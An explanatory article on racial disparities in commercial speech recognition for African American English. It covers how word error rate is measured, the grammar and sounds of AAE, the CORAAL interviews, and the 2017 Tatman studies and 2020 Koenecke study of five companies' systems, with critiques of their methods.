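# Racial disparities in commercial speech recognition for African American English

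## Word error rate and African American English

Commercial speech recognition systems, which turn recorded speech into text, have made more errors on Black Americans' speech than on white Americans' speech. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five companies' systems and found average error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Much of the research on this difference concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many but not all Black Americans speak. Researchers usually compare it with mainstream American English, the variety that US schools and broadcasters treat as standard.

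Speech recognition software captions videos, takes dictation on phones and for medical records, and transcribes spoken commands for assistants in phones, cars and household appliances. People who cannot hear a video or use a keyboard depend on it more than others do. Companies also sell speech recognition through developer interfaces, which let another firm's program send in a recording and get back a transcript, so speakers may not know whose system is transcribing them. Koenecke and colleagues worried about employers using speech recognition to evaluate job interviews and courts using it to transcribe proceedings. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (ASR is short for automatic speech recognition), add that people increasingly use the software's output as the first draft of a transcript, and anyone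 who works from that draft starts with its mistakes.

### Counting errors

A test needs a recording and a reference transcript, the text that a human transcriber made from it. A scoring program lines up the system's output with the reference transcript, looking for the alignment that needs the fewest changes. It then counts the substitutions (S), where the system wrote the wrong word; the deletions (D), where it left a word out; and the insertions (I), where it added one. With N as the number of words in the reference transcript, the word error rate is

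WER = (S + D + I) / N

WER gives every word the same weight, whether or not an error changes the meaning. If a speaker says "he a pastor", a phrase from one of the interviews in the 2020 test, and the system writes "he's a pastor", one of three words is wrong, so the WER is 0.33, though the meaning is unchanged. If the speaker says "he ain't leave", which is AAE for "he didn't leave", and the system writes "he can leave", the WER is again 0.33, but a reader would understand something close to the opposite of what the speaker said.

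WER can exceed 1 because it counts added words as errors, so it is not the percentage of words missed. If someone answers "yeah right" and the system writes "yeah all right then okay", it has inserted three words into a two-word reference, and the WER is 3/2, or 1.5. Very short replies are prone to this, which is one reason to leave them out of a test. Koenecke and colleagues required at least five words per clip.

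The race gap is the difference in WER between Black and white speakers. The 2020 averages were 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points or a ratio of about 1.8. If a new version of every system halved both error rates, the gap would fall to 8 points but the ratio would stay the same, so the disparity could accurately be described as either narrower or unchanged.

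### The grammar and sounds of AAE

Linguists have also called AAE Black English, Ebonics, African American Vernacular English and African American Language, though they do not always use these names for the same group of speakers. Calling AAE rule-governed means that its speakers follow regular patterns, under which some sentences are well formed and others are not.

The null copula, the omission of present-tense "is" or "are", shows this well. *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, from the University of Oregon's Online Resources for African American Language (ORAAL), quotes a speaker in Washington, DC, who said of someone, "He nice". AAE speakers do not drop "am", "was" or "were" in this way, so "I coming over" is not a sentence of AAE. They omit "is" and "are" only where a mainstream speaker could shorten them. Mainstream speakers cannot shorten the "is" in "I know where he is", so AAE speakers keep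 it. Rickford (1991), in *Rappin on the Copula Coffin*, argued that the missing "is" sets AAE apart from all other American dialects. White vernacular speakers in places as distant as Mississippi, New York and Palo Alto sometimes dropped "are" but hardly ever "is", whereas the rate at which Black vernacular speakers in the same areas dropped "is" reached 80% or more.

Another much-studied pattern is habitual be, an uninflected "be" that marks a repeated action. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whereas "Sue singing" means that she is singing now. According to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, a reference work on pidgin and creole languages, "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because many churches have pools there. The same sentence about a single pool is ungrammatical because a pool doesn't move, so it can't be there habitually.

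AAE speakers also use a stressed "been" for something that began or happened long ago ("Sue BIN singing" means she started long ago and still is), an unstressed "done" for a completed action, and "ain't" for "didn't". They may drop the "-s" of a possessive or a verb, as in "my grandmother house" or "she run". Most of these features differ from mainstream English by only one short word or final consonant, so a speech recognizer has little evidence for detecting them.

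Among the sound patterns, consonant cluster reduction matters most for speech recognition research. Speakers drop the last consonant of a group at the end of a word, so "test" becomes "tes" and "risk" becomes "ris". According to APiCS Online, AAE speakers do this when the vocal cords vibrate for both consonants, as in "nd", or for neither, as in "st" and "pt". They keep both consonants in "nt", where the vocal cords vibrate only for the first. They say "accep" for "accept" but tend to pronounce the "t" in "acceptable". AAE speakers may also say "d" for the "th" of "those", and "f" or "t" for the "th" of "birthday" or "with". They may drop an "r" after a vowel, pronounce "ten" and "tin" alike, and stress the first syllable of "police".

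Many of these features also occur outside AAE. Most Americans reduce a cluster when the next word begins with a consonant, but AAE speakers stand out by also doing so before a vowel. White Southerners and New Yorkers drop "r" as well. The varieties therefore often differ in how frequently a feature occurs, and a single "tes" is weak evidence of which one a person speaks. Rhythm and melody are harder to characterize. Some linguists have found that AAE speakers use more pitch movements, and more complex ones. They have also found that syllable timing in AAE was once more even than in other American varieties but became less so over the twentieth century. ORAAL describes the regional and social patterns in rhythm and melody as understudied, which makes it harder to use them to explain recognition errors.

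### Who speaks AAE, and when

AAE has a shared core across the country but varies by region, class, age and gender. Pronunciations like "bof" for "both" are more frequent on the eastern seaboard than inland, and speakers in southwest Louisiana share some patterns with Louisiana Creole. ORAAL reports that in Detroit in the 1960s, the linguist Walt Wolfram found the sharpest linguistic boundary between the middle and working classes. Adolescents there diverged from mainstream norms more than adults did, and men more than women. Jobs may partly explain the gender differences. On the sea islands of South Carolina and Georgia, many women worked as teachers or secretaries and needed a more standard variety at work, while the men mostly worked in construction and had less contact with mainstream speakers. Early research focused on urban, working-class Black men, according to *Toward Responsible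 ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025).

The same person also speaks differently in different company. One Black teenager, known in the literature as Foxy Boston, used more AAE features with a Black interviewer than with a white one. People generally use fewer of these features in formal interviews than in casual talk. Many of the recordings used to test speech recognition are interviews, so speakers may use fewer AAE features in them than they do at home.

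Race and dialect are therefore different variables. ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* describes African American speech as a continuum: some African Americans speak something close to mainstream English, and some people who are not African American use AAE features. Researchers measure this variation with dialect density, the number of AAE features in a stretch of speech divided by its number of words. Koenecke and colleagues give an example from Princeville, North Carolina: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". Their annotator counted five features in its 13 words (three of pronunciation and two of grammar, including "done changed" and the missing plural on "name"), for a density of 0.38. In samples of 50 clips of Black speakers from each place, average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington, DC, and 0.047 in Rochester, New York,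 a fourfold difference between Princeville and Rochester.

A race gap averages over all these speakers. If AAE features cause the errors, the average will understate the problem for heavy users of AAE and overstate it for those who barely use it. But a Black speaker with a low density of AAE features can still sound different from a white speaker. *Perception in Black and White*, a paper on intonation and listeners' judgments, reports that listeners are fairly good at telling Black from white American voices. Linguists have not fully established which properties of the sound listeners use, so a count of known features could miss something that also causes recognition errors.

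### How the systems turn sound into words

Two broad designs matter for this research. In the older one, still common in 2020, an acoustic model and a language model share the work. Developers train the acoustic model on recordings, and it links sounds to speech units or words. They train the language model on text, and it estimates which words are likely to follow others. Given a recording, the system searches for the word sequence W with the highest value of

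P(audio | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model gives the first term, the probability of those sounds if the speaker said W. The language model gives the second, the probability of W occurring in English.

Features of AAE can cause errors in either term. An acoustic model trained mostly on mainstream speech may give "test" too low a score when a speaker says "tes", because the final consonant is missing. When a speaker says "he a pastor", the sounds may fit those words well, but a language model trained mostly on mainstream text will give "he's a pastor" a much higher probability, which may outweigh the acoustic score. One error can also lead to another, because the language model's score for each word depends partly on the words around it.

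In the newer, end-to-end design, developers train one neural network on recordings paired with transcripts. A common form has an encoder, which converts the audio into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which produces the text piece by piece, based on the audio and the text so far. OpenAI trained Whisper, which has this form, on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Such a network still learns which words tend to follow which, but the same network also learns the sounds, so an investigator cannot simply extract the language model and test it alone. Self-supervised models learn first from audio without transcripts, and Mojarad and Tang point out that people often run them with no language model.

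To measure how well a language model copes with a text, researchers use perplexity, which expresses how surprising the text is to the model. For a sequence of N words it is

exp( −[log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})] / (N − 1) )

where each P is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Roughly, perplexity is the number of reasonable continuations the model faces at each step. Take a three-word phrase in which the model gave the second word a probability of 1/2 and the third a probability of 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Lower means easier to predict. The calculation uses only a transcript, so it can bear on grammar and vocabulary but not on pronunciation.

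### The CORAAL interviews

Many of the studies draw their AAE speech from one source, the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of transcribed interviews with Black Americans. The linguists Tyler Kendall and Charlie Farrington edit it at the University of Oregon and first released it in January 2018. Linguists had by then studied AAE for half a century, yet, as Kendall and Farrington (2022), in *Managing Sociolinguistic Data with the Corpus of Regional African American Language*, observe, almost none of the primary data was open to other researchers. The 2023 version holds about 160 hours of speech from about 220 main speakers. ORAAL describes eight parts:

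| Place | Recorded | Speakers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, Michigan | 1966 | 40 | Detroit Dialect Study |
| Washington, DC | 1968–1969 | 68 | Ralph Fasold's study of AAE in the city |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–2004 | 16 | North Carolina Language and Life Project |
| Lower East Side, New York City | 2008–2009 | 10 | Kara Becker's dissertation |
| Washington, DC | 2015–2017 | 48 | New interviews for CORAAL |
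| Rochester, New York | 2016–2017 | 14 | Sharese King's dissertation |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 2017–2018 | 13 | New interviews for CORAAL |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017 and 2019 | 12 | New interviews for CORAAL |

Nearly half of CORAAL's speakers were recorded in the 1960s, so a study that uses the whole corpus mixes old tape recordings with digital ones. The dialect has also changed since then. Habitual be before an "-ing" verb, for example, became more common over the twentieth century. Some interviews were probably more relaxed than others, since most Valdosta speakers already knew the interviewer well and the Atlanta speakers belonged to one circle of friends. Because all of CORAAL's speakers are Black, measuring a racial gap requires white speakers from another collection, recorded by different interviewers and usually in different towns.

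The transcribers' spelling also affects word error rate, because CORAAL's text often serves as the reference transcript. *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) sets the general rule that transcribers write down differences of grammar but not of pronunciation. If a speaker says "father mother house", the transcript has no possessive "-s", and a system that adds one makes an error. If a speaker pronounces "test" as "tes", the transcript still has "test", so a system that writes "test" is correct. Where a missing sound could be a matter of either grammar or pronunciation, as with the final "d" of "named" in "The boy named Bill", transcribers use the standard spelling.

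The transcripts spell some words as they were spoken, including "aks" for "ask", "finna" for "fixing to", "tryna" and "gonna". These spellings would distort the score if left unchanged. If a system wrote "going to" where the transcript had "gonna", the difference in spelling would count as one substitution and one insertion. Koenecke and colleagues therefore converted "gonna" to "going to" in both texts before scoring. They also changed "aks" to "ask", because none of the systems wrote "aks".

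## The 2017 tests of YouTube captions and Bing Speech

In April 2017, Tatman compared YouTube captions by gender and region in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, but had no data on race. Four months later, Tatman and Kasten (2017) added race and a second system, Microsoft's Bing Speech, in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*. Researchers often cite the two papers together as early evidence that speech recognition works less well for Black Americans. For example, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* that both "further confirmed" the racial disparities in commercial systems, though only the second compared speakers by race.

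Rachael Tatman was then finishing a doctorate in linguistics at the University of Washington. Speech recognition was improving fast. Error rates of 0.27 had not been unusual a decade earlier, but in 2016 a Microsoft team reached 0.063 on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations. Tatman wanted to know whether all speakers had benefited.

Earlier work gave reasons to doubt that speech recognition worked equally well for all speakers. Tatman cites Wheatley and Picone, who found in 1991 that accuracy differed between dialects of English, and Droua-Hamdani and colleagues, who found the same for Arabic in 2012. When Microsoft released its Kinect games sensor in 2010, the device recognized Spanish but not the Castilian Spanish of Spain. Findings on gender conflicted. Ali and colleagues found in 2007 that medical dictation software made more errors for women, whereas Goldwater,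 Jurafsky and Manning in 2010, and Sawalha and Abu Shariah in 2013, found better recognition of women. For AAE, Tatman cites a 2016 study of written text by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, which found that software for identifying a text's language or analyzing its grammar performed poorly on AAE.

### Word lists in "accent tag" videos

In an "accent tag" video, people say where they come from, read a list of words aloud and answer questions such as what they call gym shoes. The format grew out of a dialect survey by the linguist Bert Vaux, and people across the English-speaking world began recording these videos in about 2011. Tatman took videos of eight men and eight women from each of five regions: California, Georgia, New England (Maine and New Hampshire), New Zealand and Scotland. She manually checked YouTube's automatic captions of all 80 speakers reading the word list.

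Such a list is very hard for a speech recognizer because the words have almost no context. When someone says "a glass of water", the language model can help, because "water" is likely after "glass of". In the accent tag list, "water" comes between "fire" and "sure", so the system has to rely almost entirely on the sound. Vaux's survey also focused on words whose pronunciation varies. "Lawyer" usually begins like "loy" in New England and California but like "law" in Georgia, and some Southerners pronounce "oil" much like "all". Some lists also included "gif" and "GPOY", an online abbreviation for "gratuitous picture of yourself". Error rates on these lists will therefore be much higher than for ordinary captions, and they cannot reflect differences in grammar.

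Tatman analyzed the error rates with a mixed-effects regression, which estimated the effects of gender and dialect while accounting for differences between individual speakers and between the years of the videos. The year mattered because YouTube captions videos soon after upload, and these videos dated from 2011 to 2016, when the software was changing. The model fit the data less well when Tatman removed either gender or dialect (p < 0.01 in both cases). A loss of fit this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the removed factor had no effect. But each speaker supplied only one recording, so the model could not separate the effect of a person's voice from that of their microphone or room.

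Tatman (2017), in *Modeling the Perceptual Learning of Novel Dialect Features*, a dissertation that covers both studies, lists how many words YouTube captioned correctly for each speaker. Those counts give the following average error rates:

| Region | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| New England | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| New Zealand | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
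| Georgia | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Scotland | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| All regions | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Accuracy varied far more between individual speakers than between these averages. YouTube transcribed 29 of 31 words correctly for one man from New Zealand, but only 4 of 27 for one woman from New England.

Scottish speakers had reliably higher error rates than Americans or New Zealanders. Tatman argued that neither population nor wealth could explain this. New Zealand has about 80% of Scotland's population and nearly the same income per person, so Google had no obvious reason to have collected less Scottish speech. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since nobody outside Google knew how much speech the company had from either country.

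Women's error rates were 14 percentage points higher than men's overall, but the gap varied widely by dialect. It was 33 points in New Zealand, 25 in New England, 9 in California and 5 in Georgia, while in Scotland men's error rate was slightly higher than women's. Adding an interaction between gender and dialect significantly improved the model's fit. According to the Eticas Foundation, Tatman's preliminary 2016 analysis of 50 videos had found a similar overall gap, with YouTube captioning 47% of women's words correctly and 60% of men's.

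These results do not bear directly on AAE because the speakers did not state their race in the videos. Tatman chose not to guess it, given how complex race and ethnicity are in both the United States and New Zealand. Some of the 16 Georgians may have been Black, but the data do not include race, so Georgia's average is not a result for Black or white Southerners.

### The pitch experiment

Women's voices are usually higher than men's, and earlier researchers had found that recognizers had more trouble with high-pitched speech. To test whether pitch explained the gender gap, Tatman recorded a woman with a mainstream American accent reading all 62 words into an ordinary headset microphone in a quiet room. Her pitch averaged 192 Hz. Tatman shifted the recording's pitch up and down in 20 Hz steps, up to 60 Hz each way, and uploaded all seven versions to YouTube.

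The captions contained 9 errors in 434 words. Tatman gives this as a WER of .002, but 9 divided by 434 is about 0.02. Pitch had no significant effect, but Tatman acknowledged that an effect would be hard to detect with so few errors. The experiment also used only one voice.

YouTube made errors on 46% of the isolated, awkward words in the accent tag videos, but it captioned nearly all words of the same kinds correctly when one woman read them slowly and clearly into a decent microphone. The word list alone therefore cannot explain most of the errors in the videos. The woman's accent probably helped, and YouTube's software may have improved since people uploaded the older videos. Careful speech and clean sound could also account for much of the difference, and both could vary by gender or region for reasons unrelated to dialect.

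Tatman later suggested on The Vocal Fries Podcast that the gender gap in the videos came from the signal-to-noise ratio, the loudness of the voice relative to the background, though she did not test this. Women tend to speak a little more quietly than men, so their recordings are noisier even with the same room and the same effort.

### One passage, two systems

Tatman and Kasten report in their abstract that YouTube's error rates differed reliably by race and dialect, that Bing's differences were not statistically reliable, and that neither system had a reliable gender gap. The abstract gives neither error rates nor the number of speakers in each group. Tatman's dissertation describes the comparison in detail but also gives no average error rate for any racial group.

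The recordings came from the International Dialects of English Archive, which Paul Meier created as a resource for actors. Speakers read "Comma Gets a Cure", a short story by Honorof, McCullough and Somerville with words chosen to cover the main vowel classes of English. Some recorded it in their kitchens and others in sound-attenuated booths. Because everyone read the same text, no speaker could have a higher error rate from choosing rarer words. The systems also received whole sentences, and they transcribed all the recordings within minutes rather than over several years of software updates.

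The errors could still be severe. KUOW's *Turns out Siri might be racist* (2017), a radio piece on Tatman's research, pairs an African American man's reading of two sentences from the story with a machine transcript. The transcript has "fell straight" for "felt stressed", "a bowl of pores" for "a bowl of porridge", and "watch the faith" for "washed her face".

When all speakers read the same text, the test covers pronunciation and rhythm but not AAE grammar. Someone who would say "he nice" at home reads whatever verbs are on the page. Reading aloud, like a formal interview, probably also brings out fewer AAE pronunciations than casual talk, so such a test will tend to understate any errors that AAE features cause.

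Tatman describes 39 speakers: 11 from Alabama, 8 from California, 8 from Michigan and 12 speakers of General American, another name for the mainstream variety. She measured each group's vowels to confirm that the regional speakers had the vowel changes linguists associate with their areas. Thirteen speakers were white, 8 African American, 4 of mixed race and 1 Native American. The archive did not give a race for the other 13, who included all of the General American speakers. These figures don't match the dissertation's appendix, which lists 50 speakers, 24 of them white, or the 48 files that Tatman sent to Bing. The count of 8 Black speakers is the same throughout.

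Of the study's eight Black speakers, six came from Alabama and two from Michigan, with none from California. All three women were 60 or older, and all five men were between 20 and 24. A difference between this group and the white speakers could reflect race, region or age, and the sample is too small to separate them.

Bing Speech, which was new, returned transcripts for only 36 of the 48 files, and many were cut short. Tatman tried several explanations, such as a limit on audio length, but none fit. The usual WER formula would have counted every word after the cutoff as a deletion, so Tatman ignored deletions and divided the remaining errors by the number of words in the system's transcript. If a speaker says "The lamb is cute" and the system writes "The lamb shoots", the usual WER is 2/4, or 0.5, while this version gives 1/3, or 0.33.

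The change was sensible, but it means the scores don't penalize omitted words. If YouTube or Bing dropped more of Black speakers' words than of white speakers' words, the scores would not reflect it. Very short transcripts also produce erratic scores. Bing returned just two words for one speaker, and some of its highest error rates came from files like that. These figures are not directly comparable with the WERs from 2020.

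| | Bing Speech | YouTube captions |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers analyzed | 36 | 39 |
| Average error rate, without deletions | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference by dialect | p = 0.21 | p < 0.05 |
| Difference by race | p = 0.36 | p < 0.05 |
| Difference by gender | p = 0.29 | p = 0.22 |

Bing's higher error rate does not necessarily mean it was the worse recognizer. To speed up the work, Tatman halved the sampling rate of the files for Bing to 11,025 Hz. This removed all sound above about 5,500 Hz, where much of the energy in consonants like "s" lies.

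Both systems had their lowest average error rate for General American speakers and their highest for Californians. The Californian result is strange, because Californians had done best in the word-list study. The General American result could easily be due to something other than dialect, since those 12 speakers were actors, voice coaches and speech therapists who spoke very clearly and generally had better recordings.

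For both systems, white speakers had the lowest average error rate of the racial groups. Black speakers had the highest with Bing, and mixed-race speakers had the highest with YouTube. This Is Gendered's *Voice recognition*, an undated web page, says YouTube's captions are about 5% less accurate for African American and mixed-race speakers than for white speakers. It is unclear whether the 5% is in percentage points or a relative difference, so the figure is at best a rough indication of the gap.

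The significant result for YouTube is also weaker evidence of a Black-white gap than it looks. It comes from an analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same average but does not identify which groups differ. Tatman writes that she left the General American speakers out of the racial comparison because their race was unknown, and on The Vocal Fries Podcast she said that she had also excluded the one Native American speaker. But her test statistic, F(4, 34), has the degrees of freedom for five groups and all 39 speakers. The test appears to treat "unknown" as a racial group, and 12 of the 13 people in that group were professional speakers. Some or even most of the significant difference by race could therefore come from YouTube transcribing professional speakers more accurately than everyone else. A direct comparison of the Black and white speakers would be more informative,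 but Tatman does not report one.

### Differences that the samples could not detect

Bing's results did not differ significantly by race, but the study may have included too few people to detect a difference. That explanation is at least as plausible as Bing performing equally well across racial groups.

Bing and YouTube could have had identical race gaps and still produced a significant result for one and not the other, because Bing's scores varied more. By a rough calculation, if Bing had transcribed all 8 Black speakers and 13 white ones, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' average scores would be about 17 points in either direction. If the true gap had been 16 points, the size that Koenecke and colleagues found in their much larger 2020 sample, a study like this would have missed it about half the time. For YouTube, the margin would be only about 7 points.

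Tatman also calculated that the study would have needed at least 24 speakers per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a dialect difference as large as the one in YouTube's captions. It had 8 to 12, and she had already used every suitable recording in the archive.

Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues (2020) had the same difficulty with a larger test set in *Artie Bias Corpus*. They tested DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open speech recognizer, on 1,712 clips of volunteers reading sentences. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The rate was 2.74 points higher for women than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the system was trained further on other recordings, the gap was 2.8 points and was significant. The two gaps are practically the same, so statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a system treats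 two groups equally.

The same caution applies to the gender gap, which was large in the word-list study but did not recur in the passage study. Meyer and colleagues call these results conflicting and say there are too many unknowns to determine the cause. Google could have changed the captioning system between the two studies, and connected text may have made quiet or noisy recordings easier to transcribe.

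The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Most of the original gap came from New Zealand and New England, and the passage study included no regional sample from either. The gap had been only 9 points in California and 5 in Georgia, the closest matches to the places the passage study did include, and a sample of 17 women and 22 men could easily miss gaps that small. A later audit of captions for TED talks found lower accuracy for men, so there is little reason to treat the 2017 gender gap as a general property of speech recognition.

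### The training-data explanation

Tatman favored training data as the explanation for all the differences. Tatman argued that no dialect is inherently hard to understand, because human listeners can learn any variety of a language with enough exposure. Some earlier systems had also recognized women better than men, so nothing about women's voices makes errors unavoidable. A recognizer learns by reducing its errors on its training recordings, so if most of them come from one group, it will fit that group's speech best.

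She could not check this for YouTube or Bing, because Google and Microsoft did not disclose whose speech they had trained on. Instead, she examined public collections that researchers use to build similar systems. About 69% of the speech in TIMIT, one of the most widely distributed, came from men. Switchboard had too few women, Southerners and people without a college education. The papers that introduced other collections, such as the AMI recordings of meetings, gave no information on speakers' gender or dialect. These findings make the explanation plausible, but they are evidence about the data researchers commonly use, not about YouTube's or Bing's systems.

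Tatman also described how an early imbalance in training data could sustain itself. Google had trained on recordings from its users, and the first people to buy new devices were more likely to be white, educated and well-off. On The Vocal Fries Podcast, one of the hosts said she had given up on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because it did not understand her. Tatman replied that people who stop using a system for that reason also stop supplying the recordings that might improve it. She said she did not know exactly what companies did with users' speech.

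A proper test of the training data's effect would require training the same system on different mixtures of speakers, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the errors. Outsiders could not do this with a commercial product. They could only submit recordings and read the transcripts, and they could not be sure that the system stayed the same from one month to the next. If the error rate was higher for Black speakers, they could not tell whether the cause was too little AAE in the acoustic training data, a language model trained on mainstream text, or noisier recordings.

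An open system allows a more direct test of Tatman's explanation. Meyer and colleagues knew that DeepSpeech's training data was mostly American, and they found character error rates of 21.5% for US accents and 40.5% for Indian accents. They then fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They first used 62,718 clips from many kinds of speakers, then 4,527 clips of Indian English. The error rate fell to 32.8% for Indian accents and 19.4% for US accents. Training data clearly mattered, but a gap of about 13 points remained. Meyer and colleagues had no labels for race or AAE, so their experiment supports Tatman's explanation for accents in general but doesn't show how much of the race gap it accounts for.

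## The 2020 test of five companies' systems

Tatman and Kasten used recordings of eight Black speakers all reading the same story. For the 2020 test, Koenecke and colleagues used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. These speakers talked freely, so the results could reflect AAE grammar as well as pronunciation. Most of the team were computer scientists and linguists at Stanford University, including Rickford, who had written on the missing "is".

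The researchers tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft in late May and early June 2019, according to The New York Times' *There Is a Racial Divide in Speech-Recognition Systems, Researchers Say* (2020). Four of the companies sold online speech recognition, which the researchers paid for as ordinary customers. To test Apple's free recognizer, they had to build an iOS app, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*. Apple's tool produced words while processing the audio, whereas the other four seemed to process a whole clip before finishing the transcript. That may be why Apple had the highest error rates. The companies did not disclose whether Siri or Alexa used the same technology, so the results strictly apply only to the developer tools as they were in mid-2019.

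### Interviews from five places

The Black speakers came from three CORAAL sites: 21 from Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in eastern North Carolina; 39 from Washington, DC; and 13 from Rochester, a mid-sized city in western New York. CORAAL lists only 16 main speakers for Princeville. The study's count may be higher because other people joined some of the interviews.

The white speakers came from Voices of California, a Stanford collection of interviews from across the state. Koenecke and colleagues used interviews recorded in 2014 with 17 speakers from Sacramento, the state capital, and interviews recorded in 2017 with 25 speakers from Humboldt County, a rural and mostly white area in the north. All the CORAAL interviews in the test dated from 2016 except those from Princeville, which an earlier project had recorded on cassette in 2004.

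The five sites had 217 interviews. The researchers kept adults whose recordings had generally good sound, and in California they kept only non-Hispanic white speakers. From each interview they cut the longest stretches in which only the interviewee spoke, starting and ending at natural pauses. The clips lasted at least 5 seconds and were capped at 50 because some of the systems could not transcribe anything longer. They contain more storytelling than quick back-and-forth, and are very different from the short commands people give voice assistants.

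### Cleaning the transcripts

The transcribers for CORAAL and Voices of California followed different conventions, and the five systems' output also varied in format. One transcript might have "5" and another "five". Before scoring, Koenecke and colleagues put all the transcripts into one format. They removed punctuation and capitals, wrote numbers as words, and standardized variable spellings, including "aks" and "gonna", so that "cuz" became "cause" and "tryna" became "trying to". They also deleted swear words and fillers such as "um" and "huh", because some systems left these out and others did not.

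The cleaning left grammar alone, so a system that supplied a missing "is" still made an error.

The human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL clips and 11% of the Californian ones. The systems mostly skipped these passages, so the researchers deleted the marks and scored the rest. Dropping the clips with unintelligible passages gave nearly identical results. The systems also often wrote "humble" for "Humboldt" and had difficulty recognizing "Tarboro" and "Yurok", but dropping the clips with difficult city names made no meaningful difference.

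Competent transcribers disagree about what a correct transcript is. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, compared four human transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL interviews, one from CORAAL's linguists and three from professional services. When they scored the human transcripts against one another, the word error rate was between 10% and 20%. The scores of two recognizers varied by about 5 points depending on which human transcript was the reference. The largest source of differences was how strictly transcribers wrote down fillers, false starts and repetitions. The next largest was AAE grammar, which some professionals may have standardized.

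The 2020 cleaning removed fillers, which dealt with some of the differences in transcription style. If the Californian transcribers happened to write in a style closer to the systems' output, that would explain a few percentage points of the race gap, but not all 16. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Koenecke and colleagues published their code and the CORAAL transcripts but, for privacy reasons, released only error rates for the Californian speakers.

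### Matching the clips

After cleaning the data and dropping clips with fewer than five words, the researchers had 4,445 clips from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers. They then used propensity-score matching to select comparable subsets, because age and gender also affect error rates and could have skewed a raw comparison by race.

A logistic regression estimated the probability that a clip came from a Black speaker, given only the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. The researchers then paired clips from the two groups that had almost exactly the same estimated probability, using each clip at most once and discarding those without a close match. Paired clips could differ in the speaker's age or gender, but the two groups had similar mixes overall. About half the clips remained, with 2,141 from each group, averaging 17 seconds and totaling 19.8 hours. The sample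 still included all 73 Black speakers and 42 of the 51 white speakers. Men spoke in 44% of the clips, and the average age was 45.

Clips matched in this way still contain different words, which several accounts of the study leave unclear. Mojarad and Tang, for example, write that the error rate roughly doubled on more than 2,000 matched utterances "despite identical lexical content". The words were identical only in a separate set of 206 short phrases, which Koenecke and colleagues used to look for the cause of the gap. In the main comparison, people talked about different things, in different places, to different interviewers.

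### Error rates by company and gender

All five systems made more errors on the Black speakers. The paper's text gives separate figures for the best system, Microsoft's, and the worst, Apple's:

| | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.27 | 0.15 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Apple | 0.45 | 0.23 | 22 | 2.0 |
| Average of all five | 0.35 | 0.19 | 16 | 1.8 |
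| Men, average of all five | 0.41 | 0.21 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Women, average of all five | 0.30 | 0.17 | 13 | 1.8 |

The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers was nearly twice as large in percentage points for Apple's system as for Microsoft's, but the ratios were close. Even Microsoft's system, the best of the five, made more errors on Black speakers than Apple's made on white speakers, so a Black customer could not have avoided the problem by choosing a different product. Koenecke and colleagues write that error rates for Black speakers were nearly twice as large "in every case". This slightly overstates the disparity for Google's system. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), a later Google paper, puts that system's ratio at around 1.6.

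The New York Times reported that Apple and Microsoft declined to comment on the findings and IBM did not respond. A Google spokesman said the company had been working on variation in speech "for several years". Amazon pointed to a web page about its continual improvements. According to Communications of the ACM, Amazon also published a statement after the study calling fairness one of its core AI principles.

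The paper reports standard errors of only 0.004 for the Black average and 0.003 for the white one. These seem to be calculated as if every clip were independent, which understates the uncertainty, because a speaker who is hard to recognize in one clip will probably be hard to recognize in the next. In the worst case, all of a person's clips would have the same error rate, and the study would really have only 73 observations for Black speakers and 42 for white speakers. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the gap would then be about 6 points either way. The gap is 16 points, so chance is not a serious explanation for it, although it was for some of the 2017 results.

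The averages are less reliable as a measure of how many words the systems got wrong. Stanford News wrote that the systems misunderstood 35% of the words Black speakers said, but the study calculated an error rate for each clip and then averaged those rates. A five-word clip therefore counted as much as a hundred-word one, and a couple of mistakes in a short clip produce a very high rate. *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with pooling all the words, using speech from a control group and people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. Averaging by clip gave error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than pooling, but the difference between the groups stayed about the same. If the same is true of the 2020 data, 0.35 and 0.19 are both somewhat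 too high as shares of misunderstood words, but the gap between them is about right.

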